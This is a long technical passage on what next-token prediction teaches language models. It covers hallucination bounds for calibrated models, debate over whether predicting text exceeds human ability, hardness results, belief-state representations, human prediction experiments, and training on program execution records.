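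Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, work out how often a model has to invent facts of this kind. Their example is a post about what a woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. They assume ideal conditions in which every training document is true and contains at most one such statement, the documents are independent samples, and nothing in them gives evidence about which unseen statements are true.

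They also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast is 30 percent. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with a given probability have, on average, that probability in real text. Under these conditions, with probability at least 0.99,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

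Here n is the number of training documents and M is the share of them whose statement appears exactly once in the corpus. If there are a million documents, half of them with a statement that appears nowhere else, and a million plausible false statements for every true one, then a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 49 percent of the statements it generates.

The share M estimates what fraction of the statements in the next documents will be new, which nobody can observe directly. If half the statements in a large sample occur only once, about half of the next ones will be new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model must therefore give new statements about half of its probability. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so almost all of that probability falls on falsehoods. A model that only repeated statements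 from its training data would avoid this, but it would give new statements zero probability when they make up half of real text, so its miscalibration would be about one half.

The argument doesn't explain why a model would invent references. Kalai and Vempala point out that even papers nobody cites appear on their authors' pages and in several indexes. Models have still invented many references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason. The argument also doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

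Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compare generating text with a classification task. Half of the test strings are valid ones from real text and half are errors picked at random from the set E of all plausible errors. The model serves as the classifier, accepting a string if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|. They show that

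generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid strings and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts an error. That string has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. If the classifier instead rejects valid strings, calibration still requires the model to put as much probability on rejected strings as real text does. The valid ones are too few and too improbable to absorb it, so most of it goes to errors.

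A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and one right one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. With 100 million training examples, correction terms reduce this lower bound to about 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the bound, so the bound cannot be raised much.

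In the same work, DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. Reasoning could fix this error because the prompt contains everything needed to count, but it can't work out a birthday that the training data don't contain.

In this account, hallucination comes from a finite sample. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that matched the document process exactly would make no errors about birthdays if the corpus contained only true ones. Corielli's gap would remain even then. If asked to continue the bug report, that model would print a second timing that some user might well have posted, but no run would have produced it.

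### Correct by its own objective

Kalai and Vempala largely accept that a calibrated model which invents a birthday is doing exactly what it was trained to do. They argue that prediction and generation are the same calculation, but that people want different things from them. On a phone keyboard, "sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna", whoever is typing. If the model instead generates the whole story of someone's lunch, the story is almost certainly false. They conclude that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

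The log loss pushes models toward calibration. Suppose the strings to which a model gives high probability make up 50 percent of real text, but the model gives them a total probability of 60 percent. Scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss can't have this error if its network can make the adjustment. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-token training and less so after reinforcement learning.

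Even given this reply, it is wrong to describe the model as imitating the author. The author of an obituary writes a date because a relative supplied it, and an author without the date would usually leave it out. Kalai and Vempala remark that a completion in which the writer admits to having no idea is unlikely if the training data contain no such retractions. Most pages come from people who had something to report, so a model can match these pages closely and still have very few examples of what an author does when a fact is missing.

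Sampling also hides the uncertainty in the model's probabilities. If a model gives all 365 dates equal probability, its entropy is about 8.5 bits, and a program that reads the probabilities can detect that the model has no answer. But the generated sentence contains a single date, and it would read the same if the date had come from a birth certificate. Corielli's coin is a harder case because the model gives one answer a high probability. No calculation on the text-only distribution reveals the gap, so Corielli argues for an outside check with access to the facts.

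Kalai and colleagues argue that language models need not hallucinate. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would predict web pages very poorly. Training after the next-token stage can move a model in this direction, but they argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with a 1/365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

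## Why predicting a writer can be harder than being one

The text before a token can fully determine it and still be of little help in predicting it, because working the token out takes too long. The writer may have avoided the long calculation by doing the work in a different order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, built an argument on this difference in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He uses "GPT", OpenAI's name for its language models, to refer to such models in general.

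Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He suggests that the difficulty of this task doesn't stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. He was answering a common argument that models trained to imitate human text won't learn abilities that humans lack, because imitating humans can't require such abilities.

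### Pages that are easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the two primes, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer of that entry picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor that has seen only 8633 has to find its prime factors, which by trial division means trying 24 primes. With much larger primes, the multiplication is still quick but the search becomes infeasible, as in Cao and Vempala's example of a large number followed by its factors.

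Suppose the writer picks two primes at random, each from its own list of 1,024, and writes their product followed by the primes. Each entry then contains 20 bits of randomness. A perfect predictor loses those 20 bits on the product and nothing on the primes. A predictor that can't factor loses up to 10 more bits on the first prime, then gets the second by division. (The lists would have to be vastly longer to keep a real computer from factoring the product.) If the writer had put the primes first, both predictors would lose 20 bits, because multiplying is easy.

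Yudkowsky's next example uses hash functions, which turn a text into a short string of digits. They are quick to calculate and, by design, impractical to reverse. If a page lists each hash before its original text, the writer only had to hash the text, but a predictor has to work out the text from its hash. He contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network could fill such a page by inventing a text, hashing it and printing the hash first.

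Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion that a GAN that has to complete a given text convincingly faces an even harder task than next-token prediction. The GAN's advantage therefore comes from choosing the order of its work. A language model also lacks this advantage when it generates a page from left to right with each hash before its text, so it is likely to print a plausible hash and then a text that doesn't match it.

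Other pages report events. Someone writing a news story or a paper's results section had to find out what happened, which is often much easier than predicting it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 AGI Friday newsletter post, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case notes on a new disease that they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever, and the doctor records both. To predict the fever accurately from the first half of the note, a model needs something like a theory of the disease. It may not be able to predict the fever with certainty, since the fever can depend on facts that the note omits. But if three in four such patients develop a fever, a model that has read enough notes can learn that proportion even if no doctor ever wrote it down. Program output is another example, since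 the writer only had to copy it.

Writers make mistakes, and a predictor has to anticipate them. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays someone by guessing which errors that person will make, without being error-prone herself. Much text also took hours or days to write, while a model computes each prediction in a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle that someone wrote in an hour, though commenters noted that some people improvise rap battles.

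In what Yudkowsky calls perhaps the simplest case, someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". If a mind that had read everything this person ever posted gave "mongo" a probability of 20 percent, its loss on the word would be 2.3 bits, against 15.6 bits for a uniform guess among 50,000 words. The speaker did not need that predictive skill to say the word. Yudkowsky thinks most of the predictor's work lies in inferring who is speaking and what they are thinking.

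He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". This combines two claims, that next-token training keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level and that predicting internet text is harder than being a person.

### Strings that are easy to check and hard to continue

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a general result of the kind that the list of primes suggests. Their strings consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One example is

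(A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ A₃) ∧ (A₁ ∨ ¬A₄), followed by 1101

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The digits 1101 make A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false. Checking the string only requires substituting these values. A₁ is true and appears in both brackets, so the formula is true. Among strings that begin with this formula, all assignments that make it true are equally probable.

The first digit after the formula is therefore 1 with a probability equal to the share of working assignments in which A₁ is true. Four variables have 16 possible assignments. All eight with A₁ true work, and so do three of the eight with A₁ false, so the probability is 8/11, or about 0.73. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and in the worst case no known method avoids an enormous search.

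The proof shows that an accurate next-token predictor could determine whether any given formula has a working assignment. Given a formula F, we can add a new first variable B to make the formula "B is false, or F is true". This new formula always has a working assignment, because B can be false, but B can be true only if F has a working assignment. So the first digit of the assignment has a probability above zero of being 1 exactly when F has a working assignment. Computer scientists generally believe that no program can decide whether one exists for every formula in a time that grows only polynomially with the formula's length.

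More training doesn't get around the result. Lin and colleagues let the model's parameters take any values, including values that no training procedure could find, and let the number of parameters grow polynomially with the length of the strings. They assume that satisfiability can't be solved in polynomial time even with this help, a standard assumption written NP ⊄ P/poly. Under this assumption, no such model that runs in polynomial time can compute the probabilities, or even approximate them all to within a constant factor. A table of precomputed answers would work, but its size would grow exponentially.

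Lin and colleagues also describe a kind of model that is in the writer's position. It generates some hidden text first, then the text that the reader sees. For example, it could choose a hidden assignment and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. Producing such formulas is easy, but calculating the probability of one requires summing over every assignment that could have led to it.

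A corpus filter can create the same difficulty. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) combines a language model with an easy yes-or-no check and discards every text that fails. If P ≠ NP, then for some fast model and fast check, no fast next-token model can generate exactly the texts that remain. Corpus builders also select documents by applying checks, but an ordinary filter, such as one that removes comments by bots, probably doesn't create this difficulty.

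These theorems concern the worst case. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most collections of easily checked strings are this hard to predict. Even random formulas vary widely in difficulty, and programs that solve them slow down near a particular ratio of clauses to variables. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) takes its test data from near that ratio to see whether looking ahead helps a model. Few web pages print a formula and its solution, so the effect on the average loss of a real corpus is probably tiny, even though on some easily checked strings no model of feasible size reaches the lowest possible loss.

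### Memory for producing and memory for predicting

We can also compare a writer with a predictor by the memory each needs. A hidden Markov model is a simple process with an internal state that observers can't see. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Its three states are S₀, which emits 0, S₁, which emits 1, and S_R, which emits 0 or 1 with equal probability.

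The process is always in one state, but a predictor that starts reading at an unknown point has to infer that state from the tokens. It does this by keeping a probability for each state and updating these probabilities after each token. To get the new probability of a state, it takes each possible previous state's probability, multiplies it by the chance of emitting that token and moving to the new state, and adds up the results. It then rescales the totals so that the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

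| Tokens so far | S₀ next | S₁ next | S_R next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first token could have come from S₁, which always emits 1, or from S_R, which emits 1 half the time, so the odds in the second row are two to one. Across all possible strings, the predictor can hold seven different beliefs, although the process has only three states. Three rows of the table have the same next-token probability, 1/2, but different beliefs, and a predictor that merged those beliefs would make wrong predictions later.

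In this example the predictor is certain of the state after at most three tokens. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) describes cases where prediction always needs more memory than generation, however many tokens the predictor has seen. One is a slightly sticky coin, where each token repeats the previous one with probability, say, 0.55. The predictor has to remember the last token because the forecast depends on it. The two tokens are equally common, so this takes one bit of memory.

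A program that only has to produce the sequence can use less memory. Nine times in ten it chooses the next token by tossing a fair coin, and one time in ten it repeats the last token. A repeat then has probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, as required. The program is in the fair-coin state 90% of the time, and in that state it has nothing to remember. The other two states, "repeat 0" and "repeat 1", each have probability 0.05, and the entropy of the three is about 0.57 bits. This three-state design comes from earlier work by another researcher. Ruebeck and colleagues found the smallest possible program, which has two states and, by their formulas, needs about 0.44 bits for this sequence. The difference in memory between predicting and producing is largest when the probability of a repeat is close to 0.5.

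The program needs less memory than a predictor because its state already contains a decision about the next token that can't be inferred from the earlier tokens. Writers do something similar when they decide what to write next. The program saves about half a bit, which is hardly evidence about intelligence, but this is an exact example of a sequence that takes more memory to predict than to produce.

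Shai and colleagues then tested whether a transformer trained on next-token prediction keeps track of beliefs like those in the table. Their main test used a process with three hidden states and three tokens, whose possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They trained a small transformer on sequences from this process, recorded the 64 numbers in its final internal layer at each position, and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct beliefs. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting the map, the outputs collapsed to a point.

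In a second process, the first two digits are random, and the third is 1 only if they differ. A predictor of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this match when they combined all the layers, but not in the last layer alone. So these networks had learned to represent the predictor's uncertain belief about the state, which is more than they needed to predict the next token. The evidence comes from small networks and artificial sequences, and a linear map shows only that the information is present, not how the network uses it.

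### People doing the model's job

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text until they got it right. From the number of guesses, he estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters. The range is wide because the guesses show how a person ranks the possible letters but not how probable they think each one is.

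Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. On their website, 60 participants saw random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each position, they guessed the most likely next token and then saw the correct one. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 56 percent of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent, so practice didn't help much.

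Tokens are an awkward unit for people, who don't know how a model's vocabulary splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because the splitting had confused people or because the remaining words were easier for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models may also do better because they store more general knowledge than people.

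The loss measures more than whether a predictor picks the most likely token, but nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a second experiment, 54 participants saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one produced by a small GPT-2 model, and chose one of 11 possible odds between them. The payoffs rewarded honest odds even for participants who could guess how the model behaved. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that human perplexity (2 raised to the average loss in bits) was worse than the small GPT-2's.

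This estimate is much less reliable than the first result, because it covers only 120 positions and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Earlier estimates also vary. One widely quoted presentation gave humans a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues found that the 12 came from a curve fitted to much weaker models and extended far beyond the data. They consider a 2022 study closer to their own. In that study, the combined guesses of 50 people on a podcast transcript were correct 28 percent of the time, against 36 percent for GPT-2.

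The participants could write far more coherent text than GPT-2 could. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, some of which depend on facts that few people know. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but they had already passed people at predicting text, the task they were trained on, while remaining well below them at writing it, so skill at one doesn't imply skill at the other.

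### Predictors with limited resources

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI alignment, agreed that next-token training has no ceiling at the human level but rejected Yudkowsky's reasoning for the stronger claim. He argued that human brains also try to predict what their senses will deliver, a task that has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend whose work on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson required a model of vast numbers of particle collisions passing through complicated detectors and computers. In his view, the two tasks are equally general if resources are unlimited, and people and language models differ in which data they predict, how their machinery works, and what limits it.

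Scott Alexander also compares next-token training to how the brain learns, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensation and adjusting itself to predict better. A child learns addition partly because it is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander admits that this account is oversimplified and that the match with next-token training is close but not exact.

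Kulveit's second point is that predicting made-up words would take so much data and computation that a realistic network would do better to use its limited capacity elsewhere. On a page headed "random numbers", for example, it would spread its probability over the possible numbers rather than try to predict each one. He similarly argues that random human errors are as unpredictable as lottery numbers, while the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that caused it. If so, a predictor could come to reason like a person in some respects because doing so is an efficient way to lower the loss. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference that models will think unlike people, although Kulveit also allows that a network might predict human output in very inhuman ways.

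Christiano illustrated the point about limits with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Optimal play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a trained policy that wins 33 percent of the time hasn't learned to break the encryption, and describing its task as extremely hard would be misleading. Breaking the encryption would reduce a predictor's log loss on the opponent's move from 1.58 bits to zero. If partly understanding the encryption doesn't improve prediction, though, training has no gradual path to breaking it.

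The doctors' case notes are different, because every regularity a model learns from them lowers its loss a little. Whether training leads beyond human ability therefore depends on how much of the remaining loss is like the loss on the case notes and how much is like the loss on the encrypted move. Yudkowsky's examples include both kinds. He grants that no model will factor large products, and uses that example only to show that a predictor can need more ability than the writer.

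### Chess games with the result at the top

A commenter called titotal raised a more practical objection. Suppose developers train a model on every recorded chess game between humans, but none played by computers. The model would learn to predict the moves of strong human players, and would lose to Stockfish, a program built to win. In that sense, titotal argued, imitation does limit ability.

Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. Chess files, for example, usually list the result above the moves. Shlomi thought that prompting a good predictor of such files with a White win, then having it predict White's moves, could produce superhuman play.

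Bayes' rule shows how this would work. Suppose humans in some position play move A 90 percent of the time and win 20 percent of those games, and play the better move B 10 percent of the time and win 80 percent. Among all games from this position, 18 percent are wins with A and 8 percent are wins with B. After a heading that announces the win, the predictor with the lowest loss gives B a probability of 8/26, or about 31 percent, up from 10 percent. The same shift happens at every later move, so the predicted play is better than the play in the database. But a winning move that humans almost never play remains improbable, and the predicted wins are against human opponents. titotal replied that this is still pattern matching on human games, a limit that Stockfish doesn't have.

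When a game record gives the result before the moves, a model trained to predict such records can play better than the people whose games it learned from, though how much better depends on what those people tried. The prediction objective doesn't limit the model to human-level play, even if the corpus contains only human games.

### The claim that survives

Kulveit and Christiano both accept that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Lin and colleagues' strings show that some of the remaining loss may be beyond any feasible model to remove, and in Shlegeris and colleagues' experiment even small models did better than the participants. Anyone who thinks that human text caps a model at human level needs a reason based on the network, the data or the training procedure, because the objective doesn't impose that cap.

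In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky qualified his claim that GPT's task is harder than being a human, explaining that he had meant only that being a human isn't enough to solve it. Kulveit thought even this comparison was ill-defined unless a level of performance was specified for each task. People can do the human task but would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4, while GPT-4 would fail the human task. A phone can store a 50,000-digit number, which no person can memorize, but nobody concludes that being a phone is harder than being a human.

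Another commenter suggested reading the sentence as a comparison with actual human performance, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. The commenter added that nearly every task is harder in this sense, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and that a system trained on one of them won't necessarily stop at human level. On this reading, the second claim amounts to the first. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the post argues for the modest claim, while its title and last line make a bolder one, that the models themselves are predictors and not imitators or simulators. The training objective doesn't settle the bolder claim, since a network could lower its loss by copying the steps of human reasoning wherever that is the easiest way to predict human text.

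## Program outputs, logs and tables: predicting the environment

Copying the steps of human reasoning helps a model predict sentences that a person reasoned out, but many lines in a document aren't the product of anyone's reasoning. Suppose the Tallybook user exports an empty ledger and pastes the result into the forum:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "export.py", line 88, in mean_row_time
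    return elapsed / rows
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

This is a traceback, which the programming language Python prints when a program fails. A programmer wrote the division in line 88, and Python's developers worded the error message. But the error appeared in this post because the ledger had no rows, not because anyone decided that it would. Similarly, a log line such as "09:41:07 connection lost" records that a connection failed, and a cell in a table of measurements records a reading.

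A model that has read the first three lines can predict the fourth well if it has learned that divisions in Python mostly fail because the divisor is zero. That is knowledge about Python rather than about the user. The rules by which a system moves from one state to the next are its dynamics, and people often use "world model" to mean a learned version of these rules. Next-token training can teach them because, when it fits a command and then its output, it fits an environment term as well as a policy term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the same pair can also be split in the opposite order. If h is the record so far, a the next action and o what happens afterwards, then

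p(a, o | h) = p(o | h) × p(a | h, o)

On a page where the traceback comes first and the user then explains what they had typed, a model is trained to predict the traceback, and then to predict the input given the traceback. The second prediction infers an action from its result, which Zhu calls inverse dynamics. Forum threads contain both orders, so the same loss also trains the model to predict results from actions.

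### Three kinds of environment token

Environment tokens differ in what it would take to predict them.

| Kind | Examples | What would help a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Computable from the prefix | The mean of three printed timings; the sorted version of a printed list | Learning the calculation |
| Fixed by hidden state | The 48210 rows that Tallybook exported; the free space on the user's disk | Having the state in the prefix |
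| Random | The result of a coin toss; a newly generated identifier | Nothing written before the event |

The row count depends on the ledger file, one of the hidden circumstances behind the page. Even with the whole file in the prefix, counting 48,210 rows would be a lot of work for a language model. For a fair coin toss, no extra context or training data gives a better forecast than 50 percent. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses this example to define aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains however much a predictor knows because the process itself is random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it.

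The elapsed time of 12.4 seconds depends mostly on hidden state, namely the size of the ledger and the speed of the computer, and partly on small delays that vary from run to run. Some tokens look random but aren't. Python's random number generator produces the same sequence every time a program starts it from the same seed, and with seed 0 the first number is 0.8444218515250481. A model could in principle compute this number from the code in the prefix, but it is much more likely to have memorized it, because many pages contain it.

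Log loss does not distinguish hidden state from randomness, but the difference matters to someone who wants a better prediction, because they could look up the hidden state.

### The mean of three timings

Line 14 of the bug report gives the mean of 12.4, 11.9 and 12.7 as 12.33. A model that can average assigns this value nearly all its probability, and at a probability of 0.99 its loss is only 0.014 bits. Even without that ability, a model may have learned something about how means behave. In the table below, each row adds a fact to those above it, and the model assigns equal probability to every two-decimal value that is still possible.

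| What the model uses | Values left | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A mean lies between the smallest and largest timing | 81 | 6.34 |
| A third of a one-decimal number, rounded to two decimals, ends in 0, 3 or 7 | 25 | 4.64 |
| The smallest and largest timing are two of the three numbers | 9 | 3.17 |
| The third number is 12.4 | 1 | 0 |

The 81 values in the first row run from 11.90 to 12.70. In the third row, the missing timing could be anything from 11.9 to 12.7, so the mean lies between 12.17 and 12.43.

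Each row the model includes in the average lowers the loss, so training rewards partial progress toward averaging. In Christiano's example of the encrypted rock-paper-scissors move, by contrast, partly understanding the code did not help the predictor. The reward here is small, since 6.3 bits is about the loss on one or two ordinary words. But tables with means, totals and percentages are common, and calculating these values lowers the loss on all of them.

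The person who posted a table may have calculated the mean by hand or copied it from a spreadsheet. Either way, a model that learns to average from such tables has learned arithmetic, and it need not have learned anything about that person.

### Where corpora get this text

Computational notebooks store code and its output in one file, so a corpus that includes the file usually includes the printed tables and error messages. Issue threads contain pasted logs and tracebacks. Tutorials and question-and-answer pages show terminal sessions, in which typed commands alternate with the computer's output. A data file of temperature readings consists almost entirely of environment tokens, apart from its column names.

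Developers usually report a corpus's composition by source or format, which doesn't show how many of its tokens a program or an instrument produced. For example, StarCoder's developers removed bots' comments from issue threads and reported the share of events removed, but not the share of tokens.

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model whose developers deliberately added environment text to its training data. The first stage of training used 8 trillion tokens, about 30 percent of them from code-related data. The next 5 trillion tokens were 40 percent code and 30 percent records of programs and software agents at work (about 1.5 trillion tokens). The remaining 30 percent came from the first stage's mixture, because the model's scores on standard tests otherwise fell.

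Programs produced only part of the text in these records. In one of the two sets of execution records that the team used for testing, each step averaged 11.7 tokens describing the program's state and 11.2 tokens for the line of code. In the other, the averages were 18.8 and 10.0. The state descriptions therefore made up about half of those tokens in the first set and two thirds in the second.

### Predicting what a program prints

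Long before current language models, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network with about 2.5 million parameters to read a short program one character at a time and predict the number it would print. The programs could add, subtract, multiply by small numbers, branch and run simple loops. One program sets i to 8827 and c to i − 5347, then prints c + 8704 if 2641 is less than 8500 and 5308 otherwise, so the correct output is 12184.

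The network had to learn what every character did. Zaremba and Sutskever point out that consistently replacing each character with another would not have changed its task. They also report that a random guess among the 12 possible output characters is right 8.3 percent of the time. Always choosing "1" is right 12.7 percent of the time, or 20.3 percent for the first character of the output.

On sums of two nine-digit numbers, the network reached 99 percent accuracy on problems it had not seen in training. Zaremba and Sutskever measured this accuracy per character and gave the network the correct earlier digits as it predicted each one. If errors were independent, the network would get all of a ten-character answer right about 90 percent of the time. The order of training examples mattered a lot. Starting with easy programs and gradually making them harder sometimes worked worse than training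 on hard ones from the start. The best method gradually increased the difficulty but also mixed in programs of every difficulty throughout.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Given a function, the model had to either predict its output for a particular input or find an input that would produce a particular output. GPT-4, when allowed to reason in writing first, scored 81 percent on predicting outputs and 75 percent on finding inputs. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 46 and 50 percent.

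According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Code Llama generated the functions and inputs in CRUXEval, and a filter then removed functions with complicated arithmetic or many steps. So the model often failed to predict the output of simple functions of a kind it could write. Gu and colleagues also found that many models with high scores on HumanEval, a test of writing code, showed no similar improvement on CRUXEval. These results are now old, but they fit the distinction between author tokens and environment tokens quite well. A corpus of program files without their outputs trains a model to continue code as a programmer would, and only indirectly to predict what the code does.

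### Code World Model

One remedy is to train models on records of programs running. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) traces this approach to 2021, when Nye and colleagues trained transformers to predict the intermediate states of Python functions and the lines each run executed.

Meta's team did this on a much larger scale. They collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs for them, ran them, and saved the values of the local variables after every line. They recorded more than 120 million functions this way. Each record starts with the source code, then alternates between a line of code that ran and the resulting values, with an ellipsis for values that hadn't changed. If a function containing the line y = x + 1 is called with x = 3, the record shows x as 3, then that line, then y as 4.

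The team calls the executed lines "actions" and the variable values "observations". Once the program has started with a given input, Python determines which line runs next, so the actions aren't decisions. A model has to work out which branch the program takes and then copy the right line from the source code above. Both the actions and the observations are therefore computable environment tokens, even though a programmer wrote the lines.

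The team also recorded 3 million sessions in which a language model worked on software problems by typing commands and reading the results. They trained Code World Model to predict both the commands and the results, but left a random half of the results out of the loss because the results varied little.

To measure the effect of each kind of data, the team trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, then on 1 trillion more with different mixtures of data. After some further training on examples, the models were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects. The last column of the table shows the share of bugs they fixed.

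| Data added in the last trillion tokens | CRUXEval outputs, % | CRUXEval inputs, % | Bugs fixed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and execution records | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, execution records and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Execution records raised output prediction by 29 points but did not change bug fixing. Evidently a model can get much better at predicting what programs do without getting better at a programmer's work, at least at this size. The agent sessions improved bug fixing, but they contain both the agent's commands and the computer's output, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

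Accuracy also depends on whether the model writes out the intermediate steps. When the final 32-billion-parameter model had to give a function's return value immediately, in its execution-record format, it was right 58.1 percent of the time. When it wrote out the full record line by line, it was right 87.7 percent of the time, using 497 tokens on average. Free reasoning in English reached 94.3 percent but took 1,164 tokens. Most web pages print a result directly below the command, without the steps in between, so a network trained on them has to do the harder version of the task and carry out the whole calculation internally.

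Some facts about programs never appear in an output. A program that never stops leaves no final line, and a record of its first hour looks much like the start of a long run that ends. The team tested whether models could tell if a program stops, using 230 small programs, half of which stop on every input. Answering that every program stops would score 50 percent. Code World Model scored 37 percent when it answered directly and 94 percent when it reasoned first. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size, also reached 94 percent with reasoning, so training on execution records doesn't seem to have been necessary for this. The team cautions that real software is much larger and that endless loops are far rarer in it.

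### The look of an output

A model trained on program outputs may learn only what they look like. It could write a number where a number belongs, or a traceback with the right indentation, without having calculated anything. Meta's team makes a similar complaint about ordinary training on code, which they think teaches what programs look like but not enough about what they do.

For two of the three kinds of environment token, the objection is true but a weak criticism, because no predictor can do better than a spread of plausible values. Computable tokens are the only kind for which the model could have learned a further skill, and perhaps it didn't.

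The evidence on program outputs, logs and tables is mixed. Code World Model's records had a valid format at least 99.6 percent of the time, and their variable values at a given step were exactly right about 97 percent of the time. On CRUXEval, 88 percent of its final answers were right when it always chose the most probable token. So the format is easier to learn than the values, but a model that had learned only the format would get far fewer values and answers right.

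*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the remaining errors occur. On CRUXEval, strings (pieces of text) made up 46 percent of outputs but 73 percent of failures. Many of the wrong strings were well formed, so a reader who didn't run the code could easily mistake them for real output.

Rahmani then built programs that apply several functions in a row, each to the result of the last. With numbers, lists and five other non-string data types, Code World Model was right every time on programs with five functions, though there were only ten programs of each type. With strings, its accuracy was 75 percent with two functions and 25 percent with five. The model applied individual string functions correctly 95.3 percent of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have scored about 91 percent with two functions and 79 percent with five, so something about combining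 string functions made it less accurate.

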